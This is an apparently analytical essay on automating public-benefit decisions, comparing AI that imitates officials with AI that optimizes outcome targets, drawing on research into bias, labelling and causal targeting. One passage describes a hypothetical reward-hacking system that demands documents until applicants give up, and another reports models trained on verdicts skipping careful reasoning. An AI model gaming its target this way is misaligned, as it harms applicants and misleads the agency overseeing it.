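People already know roughly how officials reason. A welfare adviser can tell the woman to bring a letter from the hospital, because officers generally accept caring for a dying parent as a reason for not looking for work. The adviser would find it much harder to say what to bring if a system decided by predicting employment from 60 fields. Abiri calls this requirement "familiarity", meaning that people can recognise, anticipate and navigate how they are governed. Familiar mistakes are also easier to correct. A supervisor who reads a refusal that doesn't mention the hospital letter knows what went wrong and what to tell the officer.

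This advantage depends on the system using familiar reasons, and a system can match officers' verdicts without using them. An outcome-trained system could also become somewhat familiar. Abiri suggests plain-language rulebooks, stable categories and advance notice of changes, which an agency could publish for any system.

A more demanding argument is that bureaucracy depends on officials being moral agents, people who can be held responsible for their actions. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, say that bureaucracies have two purposes, one of which is to carry out legislation faithfully. The sociologist Max Weber's ideal official does this by putting professional duty above personal conviction. Schmitz and Bryson stress that this works only because officials respond to discipline, since they value their jobs, promotions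 and freedom. Software values none of these things, so the threat of punishment has no effect on it.

The other purpose is stewardship, which means keeping state institutions stable and capable over the long run. No rulebook covers every case, so officials must interpret vague or conflicting instructions. Schmitz and Bryson also draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that it helps when officials have different moral outlooks. A strict officer and a sympathetic one correct each other over time, and somebody in the office may question a bad instruction or report it. An agency that replaces all its officials with one system loses that variety. Schmitz and Bryson fear that such a bureaucracy would be less able to resist extreme policies, including lawful ones.

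This is a good argument for keeping officials, but a much weaker one for having AI imitate them. A model trained on 200 officers may reproduce their typical decisions but none of their disagreements, and it has no career to lose. Schmitz and Bryson would allow AI in government where clear human lines of accountability remain, staff can check that the system works, and it harms neither purpose. Those conditions are hard to reconcile with delegating to an AI whose decisions nobody checks, however faithfully it reproduces an official's reasoning.

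### Scoring reasons as well as verdicts

Frazier and Reddie's "public reasoning fidelity" is one of the more concrete attempts to make this position testable. They propose comparing AI models with citizen panels drawn by lot, and scoring the models' reasons as well as their verdicts. They argue that reasons matter in government decisions because an official's explanation affects how people frame later cases and which facts they treat as relevant.

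Frazier and Reddie would run separate tests for each field, so that a model bought for policing would face policing cases. A standing federal commission would oversee the process, and specialist committees would write the cases and keep them sealed until the test. For immigration decisions, Frazier and Reddie want a panel that reflects the communities who appear before immigration courts.

They raise several objections themselves. One is that because the score rewards similarity, a model gains marks for copying the panel's mistake about the evidence and loses them for reasoning its way to a better answer.

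They also expect the score to suffer from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it. If government contracts depend on the score, developers will train for it, perhaps neglecting methods that would help models reason better than the public. Sealed cases make this harder, though developers could still learn the style of reasoning panels tend to favour.

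On polarised subjects such as abortion or immigration, averaging the public's opposed views may produce a position that almost nobody holds. On these subjects, Frazier and Reddie would ask whether a model can represent each side fairly instead of whether it matches the average view. This is sensible for a model that drafts policy options, but it doesn't help much with an immigration case, where the system has to say yes or no.

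Technical subjects cause a different problem, because most citizens have few intuitions about topics like bank capital rules. Experts could assemble the facts and arguments for the panel, but Frazier and Reddie concede that in the most specialised fields the panel will follow whichever expert framing is most persuasive. The quality of the score then depends on the committee that prepared the record.

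The public's judgment is the wrong standard for the hardship grant, because the statute binds the decision-maker whatever a panel of citizens thinks. But the method would be fairly easy to adapt. An agency could replace the citizens with experienced officers and lawyers, give them the statute and the files, and score models against these experts' verdicts and reasons.

### Training a model of the official

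The simplest way to build a model of the official is *behavioural cloning*, the most basic form of imitation learning. It turns imitation into ordinary prediction. The developer shows the model a file, asks for the probability of each possible decision, and adjusts the model so that it gives a higher probability to the decision the officer actually made. *Imitation Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, writes the quantity to minimise as:

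> L(π) = −(1/N) Σₖ log π(aₖ | sₖ)

Here sₖ is the k-th file, aₖ is the decision recorded on it, N is the number of files, and π(aₖ | sₖ) is the probability that the model assigns to that decision. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the officer granted an application, that file adds about 0.11 to the total before averaging if the model assigned a grant a probability of 90%, and about 2.3 if it assigned 10%.

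The formula does not measure whether the officer was right. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) notes that the "expert" can follow any policy and need not be a good one. The paper's guarantees limit how far the copy falls short of the expert, so an agency that clones poor officers very accurately gets a poor system.

Disagreement between officers causes a less obvious problem. Imagine 200 applications that look identical on paper. One official handles 100 of them and grants 80. Another handles the other 100 and grants 40. The archive therefore contains 120 grants and 80 refusals for the same file, and the model has to give one probability for all of them. The average loss for some possible answers is:

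| Predicted chance of a grant | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 40% (the stricter official's rate) | 0.754 |
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.673 |
| 80% (the more generous official's rate) | 0.778 |

The loss is lowest when the system predicts 60%, which is correct in the sense that 60% of these files ended in a grant. But the agency needs decisions, and the usual approach is to grant whenever the probability is above 50%, so the system grants all 200. Neither official did that, and neither would necessarily defend it. If the officials had granted 60% and 30%, the prediction would have been 45% and, with the same cut-off, the system would have refused everyone.

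The agency could instead grant 60% of such applications at random. That would reproduce the overall rate but be hard to explain to rejected applicants. The agency could also label each training file with the official who decided it, but then it would have to choose whose judgment to apply. The officials may also have been responding to something the files don't record, such as what an applicant said at an interview, in which case training on the files can't recover their reasons.

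Collecting more files doesn't solve this. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, 2026) studies experts who make different but defensible trade-offs, such as one driver who favours speed and another who favours safety. A model trained on both may drive fast in some places and cautiously in others, with no coherent reason for the pattern. The paper proves that in some settings the pooled model does worse than an available alternative on every objective, by at least a third of the maximum possible score, even with unlimited data. The theorem doesn't show how common such settings are, and it concerns sequences of decisions. Still, a hardship model could easily combine one officer's strictness about income with another's strictness about job search, and end up stricter than either.

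Their remedy is to pool the records where the experts agree and keep them separate where they don't. An agency could do something similar by first finding the kinds of file on which its officers disagree, but it would need records that preserve the disagreement. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) distinguishes a single majority label from labels that keep each person's answer or the spread of answers. If three officers read each file and the agency stores only the majority's verdict, it can't later tell a unanimous grant from a contested one.

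According to the survey, behavioural cloning also does poorly on files unlike any in the archive, which include many of the cases where an applicant most needs an officer's judgment. The problem can grow if the system handles a case over several steps, for instance by requesting documents, because an early mistake can lead to a situation that no officer created. Foster and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, training with the logarithmic loss keeps the copy from getting worse as the number of steps grows, so the danger is smaller than theorists used to think. How accurately models of officials perform in practice has to be tested separately. Other methods try to infer the officials' goals from their decisions instead of copying the decisions.

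### Labels of fact and labels of judgment

Because the officer's verdicts may be biased, an agency might instead pay people to record plain facts about each file and use those as training data. Software could then apply the rule to the facts. This looks more objective, and many engineers would probably try it first.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether it reproduces human judgment. They invented four codes: a dress code for an office or school, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments on a forum. Each code prohibited three features. The apartment rule, for example, prohibited dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. They collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each code.

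One group recorded which of the three features each item had, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted the item as a violation if a person ticked any feature. Another group read the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people labelled every item under each condition, which gave 40,000 labels per condition for each code. Logically, the two procedures should give the same results.

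The share of people whose answers implied a violation differed between factual labels and direct judgments of violations. The difference averaged about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and about 20 for meals and pets, and the factual labels usually produced more violations. It was statistically significant for 3.5% of individual comments, 37.8% of individual meals, and 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about. For 11 of the 12 features, people judging a violation were also less willing to say that the feature was present.

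A significant gap remained in all four settings when the researchers gave another group of fact-labellers the context (clothes for an office or school, say) but still asked only about features. They tested this because the original fact-labellers might have answered differently with context, since a skirt that looks short in an office might not look short at a party. They also found that neither the order of the questions nor asking about "compliance" instead of "violation" explained the result.

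They then trained models on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct judgments on new items. In all four settings, the models trained on factual labels were less accurate and more likely to find violations where people didn't. The loss of accuracy was as large as when the researchers corrupted 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarded 50% to 95% of the data. For forum comments, training the smaller model on judgment labels improved accuracy by more than 5%, compared with about 2% from switching to a larger model.

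The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging because wrongly declaring a violation could harm someone, whereas mislabelling a photograph is a small mistake. If that is right, this leniency is part of the judgment, and a system that assembles verdicts from neutral facts will leave it out. In the hardship scheme, a clerk might record that an applicant made four job applications last month, and software might apply a threshold of ten. An officer asked whether the applicant had made reasonable efforts might look at the same file, consider the local job market, and say yes.

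Procedural fidelity therefore requires labels that record people's judgments. The agency has to show people the statute and ask them to answer its question with the consequence in mind. The size of the effect is uncertain because the participants were online workers applying toy rules, and trained benefits officers might behave differently. Someone could also argue that the fact-labellers were right and the judges too lenient. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether people should settle the facts first, though people plainly should for some legal questions, such as whether an applicant lives in the district.

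Later work has found a related problem in language models. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 697 scenarios about two people with identical qualifications but different demographic characteristics. The researchers asked each model who was likely to get the better outcome and, separately, who should. A model that distinguishes these questions might predict discrimination but still treat the two people equally when deciding who should get the better outcome. Each model's score was its rate of equal treatment in decisions minus its rate in predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.55 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored +0.52, while GPT-5.5 scored −0.14, or +0.02 without an instruction to pick one candidate.

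An agency that asks a language model "what would an officer decide?" may therefore get a different answer from one that asks "what should the officer decide?", and the size of the difference depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. Removing a single word from a simplified prompt shifted some scores by up to 0.46. When the models had to choose between identical candidates, all six favoured the one listed first in the prompt. That bias is alarming in a system that allocates the last grant in a budget.

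### The right verdict for the wrong reasons

Even good judgment labels record only a verdict unless someone also collects the reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how far a model's reasons can differ from experts' reasons even when their verdicts match. In the cases they used, experts had compared two AI-written answers, chosen the better one and explained why. The study broke each explanation into distinct reasons and counted how many of them a model also gave when it judged the same pair.

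In one case, a user asked for short advertisements for a game called Tips. The experts preferred the second set, partly because the first omitted the game's name and exceeded the length limit. OpenAI's o3 and its smaller o3-mini both chose the second set too, but o3 gave three of the experts' four reasons, while o3-mini gave none of them and praised the emoji. A test that scored only the choice would have given both models full marks. Across 19 models, the best recovered only about 40% of the human reasons.

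Wang and colleagues then trained models with different rewards. This is reinforcement learning, with agreement with the experts as the score:

| Reward during training | Human reasons recovered, general test | Human reasons recovered, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25% | 24% |
| Matching verdicts only | 21% | 17% |
| Matching verdicts and reasons | 37% | 25% |

Training on verdicts alone made the model's reasons worse. The share in which it praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, apparently because careful checking takes more work and the reward didn't require it. Rewarding reasons alone also failed, because the model began giving verdicts that didn't follow from its own reasoning. Rewarding both worked best, although the improvement on creative writing was small. If the pattern carries over to benefits decisions, an agency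 that wants procedural fidelity should pay for officers' reasons as well as their verdicts, and use both in training.

The reasons a model writes down may also differ from what produced its verdict. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, found that fluent reasons are weak evidence that a verdict is right. When a judge's verdict disagreed with the human label, readers could still infer that verdict from 87% of its explanations and inferred the correct one from only 2%. A mistaken refusal from such a system would probably come with a coherent letter justifying it.

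Someone therefore has to check the reasons, and automating this is hard in law. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) examines models that classify the outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights. When language models assessed whether the extracted rationales were sufficient, their agreement with a legal expert was mostly only fair, and on a sample of 30 documents it was too uncertain to rely on. Wang and colleagues had more success with automated scoring, but their task was easier because the scorer compared a model's reasons with a list that human experts had already written.

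### Copied bias and the law-abiding official

The best-known objection to imitating officials is that many of them have decided unfairly. In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a computer program to screen applicants. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, had written it to reduce the work of choosing candidates for interview, and hoped it would remove inconsistencies between selectors. In December 1986 two senior lecturers told the Commission for Racial Equality that the program discriminated against women and people with non-European-sounding names. The AI Incident Database records that the program's data included the school's previous admission and rejection decisions, and that the commission found the school guilty of discrimination. Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A blot on the profession*, thought the finding reflected badly on medicine as a whole.

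Behavioural cloning can also amplify a bias. Suppose officers gave grants to 70% of citizens and 45% of foreign nationals in otherwise identical circumstances, and the model can infer nationality from the language of the form. If it learns both rates accurately and approves anyone whose predicted chance of a grant is above 50%, it will approve every citizen and refuse every foreign national. The gap grows from 25 percentage points to 100. Real files vary more, so the effect would usually be smaller.

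Defenders of fidelity reply that the AI should reproduce the reasoning of a law-abiding official, and that nobody should want it to copy those officers. This is a good reply, but accepting it means losing the main practical advantage of imitation, which is that the agency already has 40,000 files to train the AI on.

Appeal decisions may be a better source of data, because they often contain reasons and someone has already looked for errors. But people who appeal are unlikely to be typical applicants, and judicial review rarely settles who should have got the money. Rulings from a tribunal that can remake the decision would be more useful. The agency could also remove decisions it knows to be unlawful from the archive, though it would miss unlawful decisions that nobody challenged.

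Balagopalan and colleagues propose collecting new judgments in idealized conditions that reduce bias. For the hardship grant, an agency could remove nationality and obvious clues to it from old files, give the files to experienced officers with enough time to read them, and ask for a decision with reasons. Lawyers could check the reasons against the statute. If three officers each spent half an hour on every file, 5,000 files would take 7,500 hours, more than four years of one person's working time. That is a lot for a small scheme, but probably not much for a national one that decides hundreds of thousands of claims.

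A language model may reduce the cost, because the agency can give it the statute and guidance directly instead of teaching it everything from examples. The agency would still need carefully judged files to test the result. According to Balagopalan and her co-authors, the simplest step a buyer can take is to use a test set of judgments specific to the intended use. A few hundred files might be enough to reveal serious problems.

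Even ideal data would reflect more than one acceptable way of deciding, because officials normally choose how much weight to give each consideration. The officials who granted 80% and 40% of the same files may both have acted lawfully. Better training conditions would remove some of their disagreement, particularly any caused by haste or prejudice. For the files where they still disagreed, someone with authority over the scheme would have to adopt a policy on weight or send the files to an official. Otherwise, the 50% cut-off, which a programmer probably chose, would determine the result.

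## The case for optimizing outcomes directly

A model of the official can reproduce what careful officers would decide without anyone finding out whether those decisions relieve hardship. Suppose two officers disagree about how much an applicant's debts should count. Supporters of outcome optimization think the agency should find out which officer's approach keeps more families housed, and adopt it. They treat officials' judgment as one of many possible policies, which an agency should keep only if it gets good results.

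### The argument from statutory purpose

Under *Padfield*, officials must use a power to promote the objects of the statute that created it. A legislature creates a hardship grant to relieve hardship, and it presumably told officers to consider income and dependants because it expected those facts to show who needed money most. If every officer considers those facts and most of the money still goes to people who would have coped without it, the scheme is failing, even if a court would uphold each decision.

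Barocas and his co-authors say a decision can be arbitrary because it is inconsistent or because, though consistent, it lacks a good reason. A coach who always picks the track team by the colour of the runners' shoes is consistent, but the colour has nothing to do with winning races. Coding written rules or copying past verdicts fixes only the inconsistency. Predictive optimization addresses the lack of reasons, because it weights each factor only by how much it helps predict the target. If the target is a good measure of the scheme's purpose, there is a good reason to use each factor.

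Supporters also have a reply to the complaint that a target replaces the procedure the legislature chose. Courts normally let officials decide how much weight to give each relevant consideration, as in *Tesco*, so the agency has to choose weights whatever system it builds. It could limit the system to income, dependants and efforts to find work, exclude nationality, and use evidence about results to decide how much a third child should count. It would then be using its freedom over weight to serve the statute's purpose. This argument seems right where the law leaves weight open. It fails when following the data would mean giving a required consideration no weight, or counting it against the people it was meant to help, as happened to parents under the employment target.

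### Officials as a standard to copy

Officials' reasoning may be a poor model for AI. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) lists ordinary failings of human decision-makers, such as fatigue, limited memory and a tendency to seek evidence for what they already believe. It cites research in which criminal sentences varied systematically with the defendant's race, and in which the results of disability benefit claims differed markedly from one official to another. Committees don't reliably help, because groups often exaggerate biases their members share.

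In *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022), Coglianese and Lai describe government as already running on "human algorithms", meaning the processes in officials' brains and the procedures that combine their decisions. These are complex, inscrutable and prone to bias, the same faults critics find in digital algorithms. Coglianese and Lai argue that the choice between the two should depend on which works better at a particular task, and that neither has to be perfect.

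The fairest way to compare a model with an officer is by how easily each can be inspected. An agency can change one fact in a file and see whether the model's answer changes. This test is less reliable on an officer, who may remember the original file and may not know her own reasons. If the agency finds a fault in the model, it can correct one system instead of retraining hundreds of people.

Speed matters too, since a hardship grant that arrives after the tenant has been evicted has partly failed. In early 2022, the US tax authority estimated that it still had as many as 35 million of the previous year's returns to process, according to Coglianese and Lai's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* in The Regulatory Review.

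Algorithms generally do better than people at forecasting or pursuing a specified goal, according to Sunstein and Gaffe's *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024). But Coglianese and Lai treat specifying the goal as a precondition for using machine learning at all. An agency has to define fairness mathematically and state exactly how much accuracy it would give up to get it, because it can't just tell a learning algorithm to be fair or reasonable. They think the agency needs enough direction from the statute and the public to do this, but the hardship statute gives almost none. Evidence that officers decide badly is a good reason to look for an alternative, but it doesn't show that any particular target is better.

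### Bringing policy choices into the open

An agency can set priorities by hand without stating the goal they serve. Johnson and Zhang (2019), in *Manual Categories Versus Machine Learning in U.S. Social Policy*, examined how local U.S. housing authorities rank applicants for Section 8 vouchers, which help poorer households pay their rent. The authorities tended to put veterans ahead of households that spent more than 30% of their income on rent, even though helping people with unaffordable rents seems closer to the purpose of housing assistance.

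Johnson and Zhang describe a "transparency paradox" in which anyone can read which groups come first on a priority list, but it is hard to discover why. They suggest that groups with more political power are better at getting onto such lists, while stigmatised people get left off. For example, someone dependent on drugs may be at high risk of homelessness but belong to no favoured category. If an authority ranked people by their predicted risk of homelessness, that person could come near the top.

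Another problem with categories is that agencies enforce them with paperwork. The paperwork is meant to keep out people who don't qualify, but it also keeps out eligible people who lack the time or knowledge to prove their eligibility. A model that uses records the agency already holds might miss fewer of them.

Their later paper, *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (2022), points out that automation in welfare bureaucracies usually replaces rules set by policymakers, rather than a wise officer with full discretion over who gets scarce help, as is often assumed. Policymakers choose some attributes, divide continuous measures such as income into categories, and decide by hand which combinations get priority. A target should therefore be compared with those rules as well as with an ideal officer.

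The housing finding suggests that the rules failed but doesn't prove it, because policymakers may have wanted to favour veterans, as Barocas and his co-authors point out. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe the priorities as a loose mix of values, including health needs, ties to the local community and ideas about who deserves help. A formal target would have forced someone to defend the preference for veterans or drop it. That would be an improvement if the preference came from lobbying. But if the legislature deliberately left several aims unranked, the person who writes the target would be ranking them in its place.

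Coglianese and Lai argue that a precise objective would help automated rulemaking satisfy the US constitutional requirement that Congress supply an "intelligible principle" when it delegates lawmaking power. But an agency or its contractor usually writes the objective, not Congress, so a precise objective may not meet that requirement.

In 2013 the organisation OrgCode developed the VI-SPDAT, a scored questionnaire that measures housing need by ranking homeless people by vulnerability. Many American cities adopted it after the federal housing department required standard assessments. According to Liu and colleagues, evaluations later found that it could miss how vulnerable some people were and that certain groups had worse outcomes, and OrgCode announced that cities should phase it out. Supporters of outcome optimization can fairly say that researchers found the problem because there was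 a score to test, although cities had already been using that score to decide who got housing.

### Choosing the action with the highest expected value

To optimize an outcome, the agency first chooses a target and says how much each possible result is worth. The system then estimates how likely each result is for this applicant under each action the agency could take. It picks the action with the highest expected value:

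> a*(x) = argmaxₐ Σ P(y | x, do(a)) · V(y)

Here x stands for the applicant's details, a for an action such as awarding or refusing the grant, y for a result, and V(y) for the value of that result. The sum runs over all possible results, and "argmax" means the action that makes the sum largest. The term do(a) means the probability is the one that would hold if the agency took action a. That probability can differ from the rate among past applicants who got the same decision, because officers had reasons for deciding those cases as they did.

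If the outcome is worth 1 when the applicant meets the target and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the probability of meeting the target. If the agency can afford only 500 equal grants, it should rank applicants by how much a grant raises that probability and fund the top 500.

Suppose the agency chooses the target "no repeat application within a year", on the theory that people who no longer need help stop asking for it. The target is cheap, because the agency's own records contain it. For a group of similar applicants, the results might be:

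| Result within a year | Agency awards the grant | Agency refuses after a long process |
|---|---|---|
| Hardship relieved, no new application | 60% | 20% |
| Still in hardship, but gives up | 0% | 50% |
| Applies again | 40% | 30% |
| **Meets the target** | **60%** | **70%** |

The system refuses the grant because 70% is more than 60%. The share of people whose hardship ends falls from 60% to 20%. Every probability in the table is correct, so a better model or more data would not change the decision.

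The mistake is in the values assigned to the outcomes. If relief is worth 1 and an applicant giving up is worth w, refusal scores 0.20 + 0.50w and a grant scores 0.60, so the system refuses whenever w is above 0.8. Hardly anyone would argue that giving up is more than four-fifths as good as getting relief. But by counting only repeat applications, the agency set w at 1, probably without discussing it. An agency can therefore publish a target without anyone noticing what it rewards. If the system also controlled how many documents to demand, it could improve its score by demanding so many that applicants gave up. This would be a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways the designers did not intend.

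The obvious fix is to measure relief itself, but then the agency has to find people who have stopped contacting it. For every 100 refused applicants, a survey might reach all 20 who recovered but only 10 of the 50 who gave up. Two-thirds of the respondents would then have recovered. If the agency assumes the same rate for all 70 who didn't reapply, it will conclude that hardship ended for 47% of refused applicants, when the true figure is 20%. The grant now looks better than refusal, but by 13 percentage points instead of 40, which might well mislead an agency deciding whether to keep funding the scheme.

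### Health costs and health needs

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that a mismatch between target and goal is one of seven recurring flaws in predictive optimization. (Barocas and Narayanan, who co-wrote the textbook, also worked on this paper.) They reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 likely examples of predictive optimization, and examined eight with serious consequences, including tools for pretrial detention, child-welfare screening and hiring. They found at least partial evidence of all seven flaws in each of the eight. Because developers publish little, some of that evidence comes from similar systems or from their own analysis. Eight cases also can't establish how often a carefully designed system would fail.

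The best-documented mismatch comes from American healthcare. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examines a commercial tool that selects patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Hospitals wanted to find the people with the greatest health needs, but the tool predicted how much each patient would cost the following year. Cost is a tempting stand-in for need because sicker people tend to need more treatment and insurers already record costs.

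The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The tool did not use race, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same, so it was unbiased in predicting cost. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. The researchers estimated that closing this gap in health would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

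A defender would reply that the agency should choose a better target, and that reply is strong here. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, the highest-risk group was 14.1% Black with total cost as the target and 26.7% Black with the number of active chronic conditions as the target. The second group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%, which is a drawback only if the goal is to find expensive patients. Human review helped much less. Doctors who considered the tool's suggestions enrolled a group that was 19.2% Black, whereas choosing the same number of patients by predicted chronic conditions would have produced a group that was 29.2% Black.

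The researchers could make this repair because the hospital held diagnoses and laboratory results, which measure health separately from spending. They also knew the tool's objective and had its inputs, outputs and eventual outcomes. They say outsiders rarely get such access to commercial algorithms. The case therefore somewhat supports the claim that a stated target makes a policy easier to audit. An agency would find it harder to repair a hardship target, because it would have no laboratory measure of hardship.

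Barocas and his co-authors suggest that the health system may have wanted to save money all along, although the case is usually described as a technical mistake. If so, the target matched the health system's goal, and the problem was the goal itself. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cutting costs was at least part of the programme's aim. Better data can't settle a disagreement about what a programme is for, though the statute may do so when a public agency runs the programme.

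### Predicting who is at risk and finding who can be helped

Another of the seven flaws would remain even if the agency could measure hardship perfectly, because knowing what will happen to someone doesn't tell the agency what a grant would change. Liu and colleagues give two examples, the first from a 2015 paper by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and others. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because umbrellas don't affect the rain and everyone knows what they do. But a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know how the patient would do with it and without it.

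A hardship grant is more like the drug. Imagine two applicants and money for one grant:

| | Chance of eviction without a grant | Chance of eviction with a grant | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Applicant B | 50% | 10% | 40 points |

A system that ranks people by risk gives the grant to A, whose debts may be so large that the grant barely reduces them. A system that ranks people by the effect of the grant gives it to B. Liu and colleagues write Y(0) for what happens to a person without help and Y(1) for what happens with it. Ranking by risk uses only the expected value of Y(0), while ranking by effect uses the expected difference between Y(1) and Y(0).

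In practice, many agencies don't even predict Y(0). They train models on what happened to past applicants, some of whom got help. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues describe a hospital model that rated asthma patients as less likely to be readmitted, because hospitals had been sending those patients to intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk. A model trained on the hardship archive could make the same mistake. If officers nearly always helped lone parents, and few of those parents lost their homes, the model would rate lone parents as low-risk and recommend refusing them.

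Targeting the people most at risk of a bad outcome can fail badly. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed an experiment with more than 53,000 New York college students, some of whom got reminders to renew their financial aid. The reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018. Reminding only the students who were least likely to apply, as an agency with a limited budget might, did very poorly, because reminders worked better on students with an intermediate or high chance of applying. In one year of the experiment, the researchers' preferred policy would have reminded half the students and kept about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

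Liu and colleagues report a similar problem in unemployment insurance. The programme required the people predicted to stay on benefits longest to attend training and employment services. A 2003 study improved the predictions but found them generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

Defenders can answer that the system should estimate the effects of actions directly, ideally with experiments. This answers the narrow criticism well, because calculating expected value requires the probability of each outcome under each action, and a system that only predicts risk leaves out half the calculation. But Wang, Kapoor and colleagues are right that this gives up much of what makes predictive optimization attractive, since an agency could no longer train a model on old files and start using it next month.

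Old files support estimates of effects only under some demanding assumptions. Applied to the hardship grant, they are roughly these:

- Officers must have both granted and refused applications from every kind of applicant. If they never refused a family with five children, the files contain no evidence of what refusal does to such a family.
- The files must record everything that influenced both the decision and the result. An officer who noticed at an interview that someone seemed unusually determined may have approved a person who would have recovered anyway.
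- One person's grant must not change another's result. If ten applicants compete for the same flat, helping one to pay the deposit may only move the problem to someone else.

Random allocation satisfies the second assumption, because chance decides who gets the money. To have an 80% chance of detecting that grants cut evictions from 30% to 25%, the agency would need about 2,500 applicants, half of whom would get nothing. It would need about four times as many to detect a five-point difference between the effects on two equally large groups, such as parents and people without children. Athey and colleagues found that their detailed estimates for individual students were noisy even with a large sample. They did better with a simple model that predicted each student's chance of applying and then estimated how the effect of a reminder varied with that chance.

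Refusing desperate people at random would also be hard to defend, ethically or in court. A more acceptable design would randomise only among applicants whom officers have found equally deserving, and only when there isn't enough money for all of them. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues recommend partial lotteries of this kind as an alternative to prediction, since by using one the agency admits that it can't tell who would do best. The lottery would also produce evidence about the grant's effects, although only for people near the borderline. Wilder and Welle, in *Balancing Learning and Targeting in Predictive Allocation*, discuss how to learn the effects of help while still directing it to people in need.

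Even with perfect estimates, an agency would still have to choose between A and B, because B would gain more from the grant but A is in deeper trouble. Liu and colleagues accept that an agency may prefer to help the worst off, but they want it to defend that choice on moral grounds rather than assume it is also efficient. If a statute calls the benefit a hardship grant, one can at least argue that the legislature cared about A's need as well as B's prospects.

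### Forecasts in a changing and unpredictable world

A model can also fail because the people it judges differ from the people in its training data. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues give the example of the Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial risk tool. Its developers trained it on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions, but in some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those cases. The tool's thresholds are badly wrong there, so courts detain too many people.

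An agency can reduce this problem by testing and retraining the model on its own applicants. That is probably enough while conditions change slowly. But if the target takes a year to measure, the agency will discover new errors at least a year late, and a single factory closure could change who needs help within weeks.

A separate critique is that nobody can predict some of these outcomes very well. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Liu and colleagues describe, researchers competed to predict events such as evictions and layoffs among families in a long-running study. Machine-learning models performed about as well as much simpler models built from a few well-chosen facts. Later interviews with the families suggested that factors the study had never recorded were crucial to these outcomes.

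Defenders can reply that even a poor forecast can be useful. If a formula with four inputs predicts eviction nearly as well as a model with 60, the agency can use the formula, print it on a leaflet and still direct money better than it does now. This is a sensible policy, but it hardly requires machine learning. Better targeting may also be the wrong way to spend the money. Liu and colleagues cite theoretical work and a German case study on predicting unemployment, which found that where help is very scarce, providing more of it usually does more good than choosing better who gets it.

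### Unequal errors, gaming and appeals

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues also argue that developers can't eliminate unequal error rates between groups through engineering. Suppose a tool assesses 100 citizens, of whom 50 will need emergency housing, and 100 foreign nationals, of whom 20 will. In both groups, it identifies 80% of the people who will need housing, and 80% of the people it flags will need it. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 citizens who won't need housing (20%) and only 4 of the 80 foreign nationals who won't (5%). When groups have different rates of need, an imperfect tool can't equalise all three percentages between them.

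This arithmetic applies to officers too, so it doesn't favour human judgment. The critique's stronger point is that officers and their managers can keep arguing about fairness as cases come up, whereas a developer who adopts one definition applies it to every decision. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), Narayanan argues that the focus on group differences has drawn attention away from other problems. He asks whether the reoffending tool COMPAS would have been just if journalists had found no racial disparity in it. People could still object to jailing someone for a crime they might commit. Choosing a better target for the tool would not answer that objection, which concerns whether the state may use such predictions at all.

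People also change their behaviour once they know what a system measures. American transplant officials considered a score for allocating kidneys that would have favoured patients with more years to gain from a transplant. They rejected it partly because patients might have had less incentive to look after their failing kidneys, since failing at a younger age would improve their chance of a transplant. An agency can reduce this problem by limiting its system to facts that are hard to fake or behaviour it wants to encourage, though this can exclude useful information. Coded rules need such limits just as much, since an applicant required to make ten job applications can send ten careless ones.

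The seventh critique is that a fair process for challenging errors costs money, which reduces the savings that developers promise. Defenders should concede this and include the cost of explanations and appeals when they compare a system with officers, who also make mistakes that someone has to correct.

### Who has to show that it works

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization is illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show how each system avoids all seven flaws. They judge systems against the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers advertise, while Coglianese and Lai compare systems with the people and procedures they would replace. A hardship model could easily fall short of its vendor's claims and still do better than the current officers, so the two sides can agree on the facts but disagree about whether to use it.

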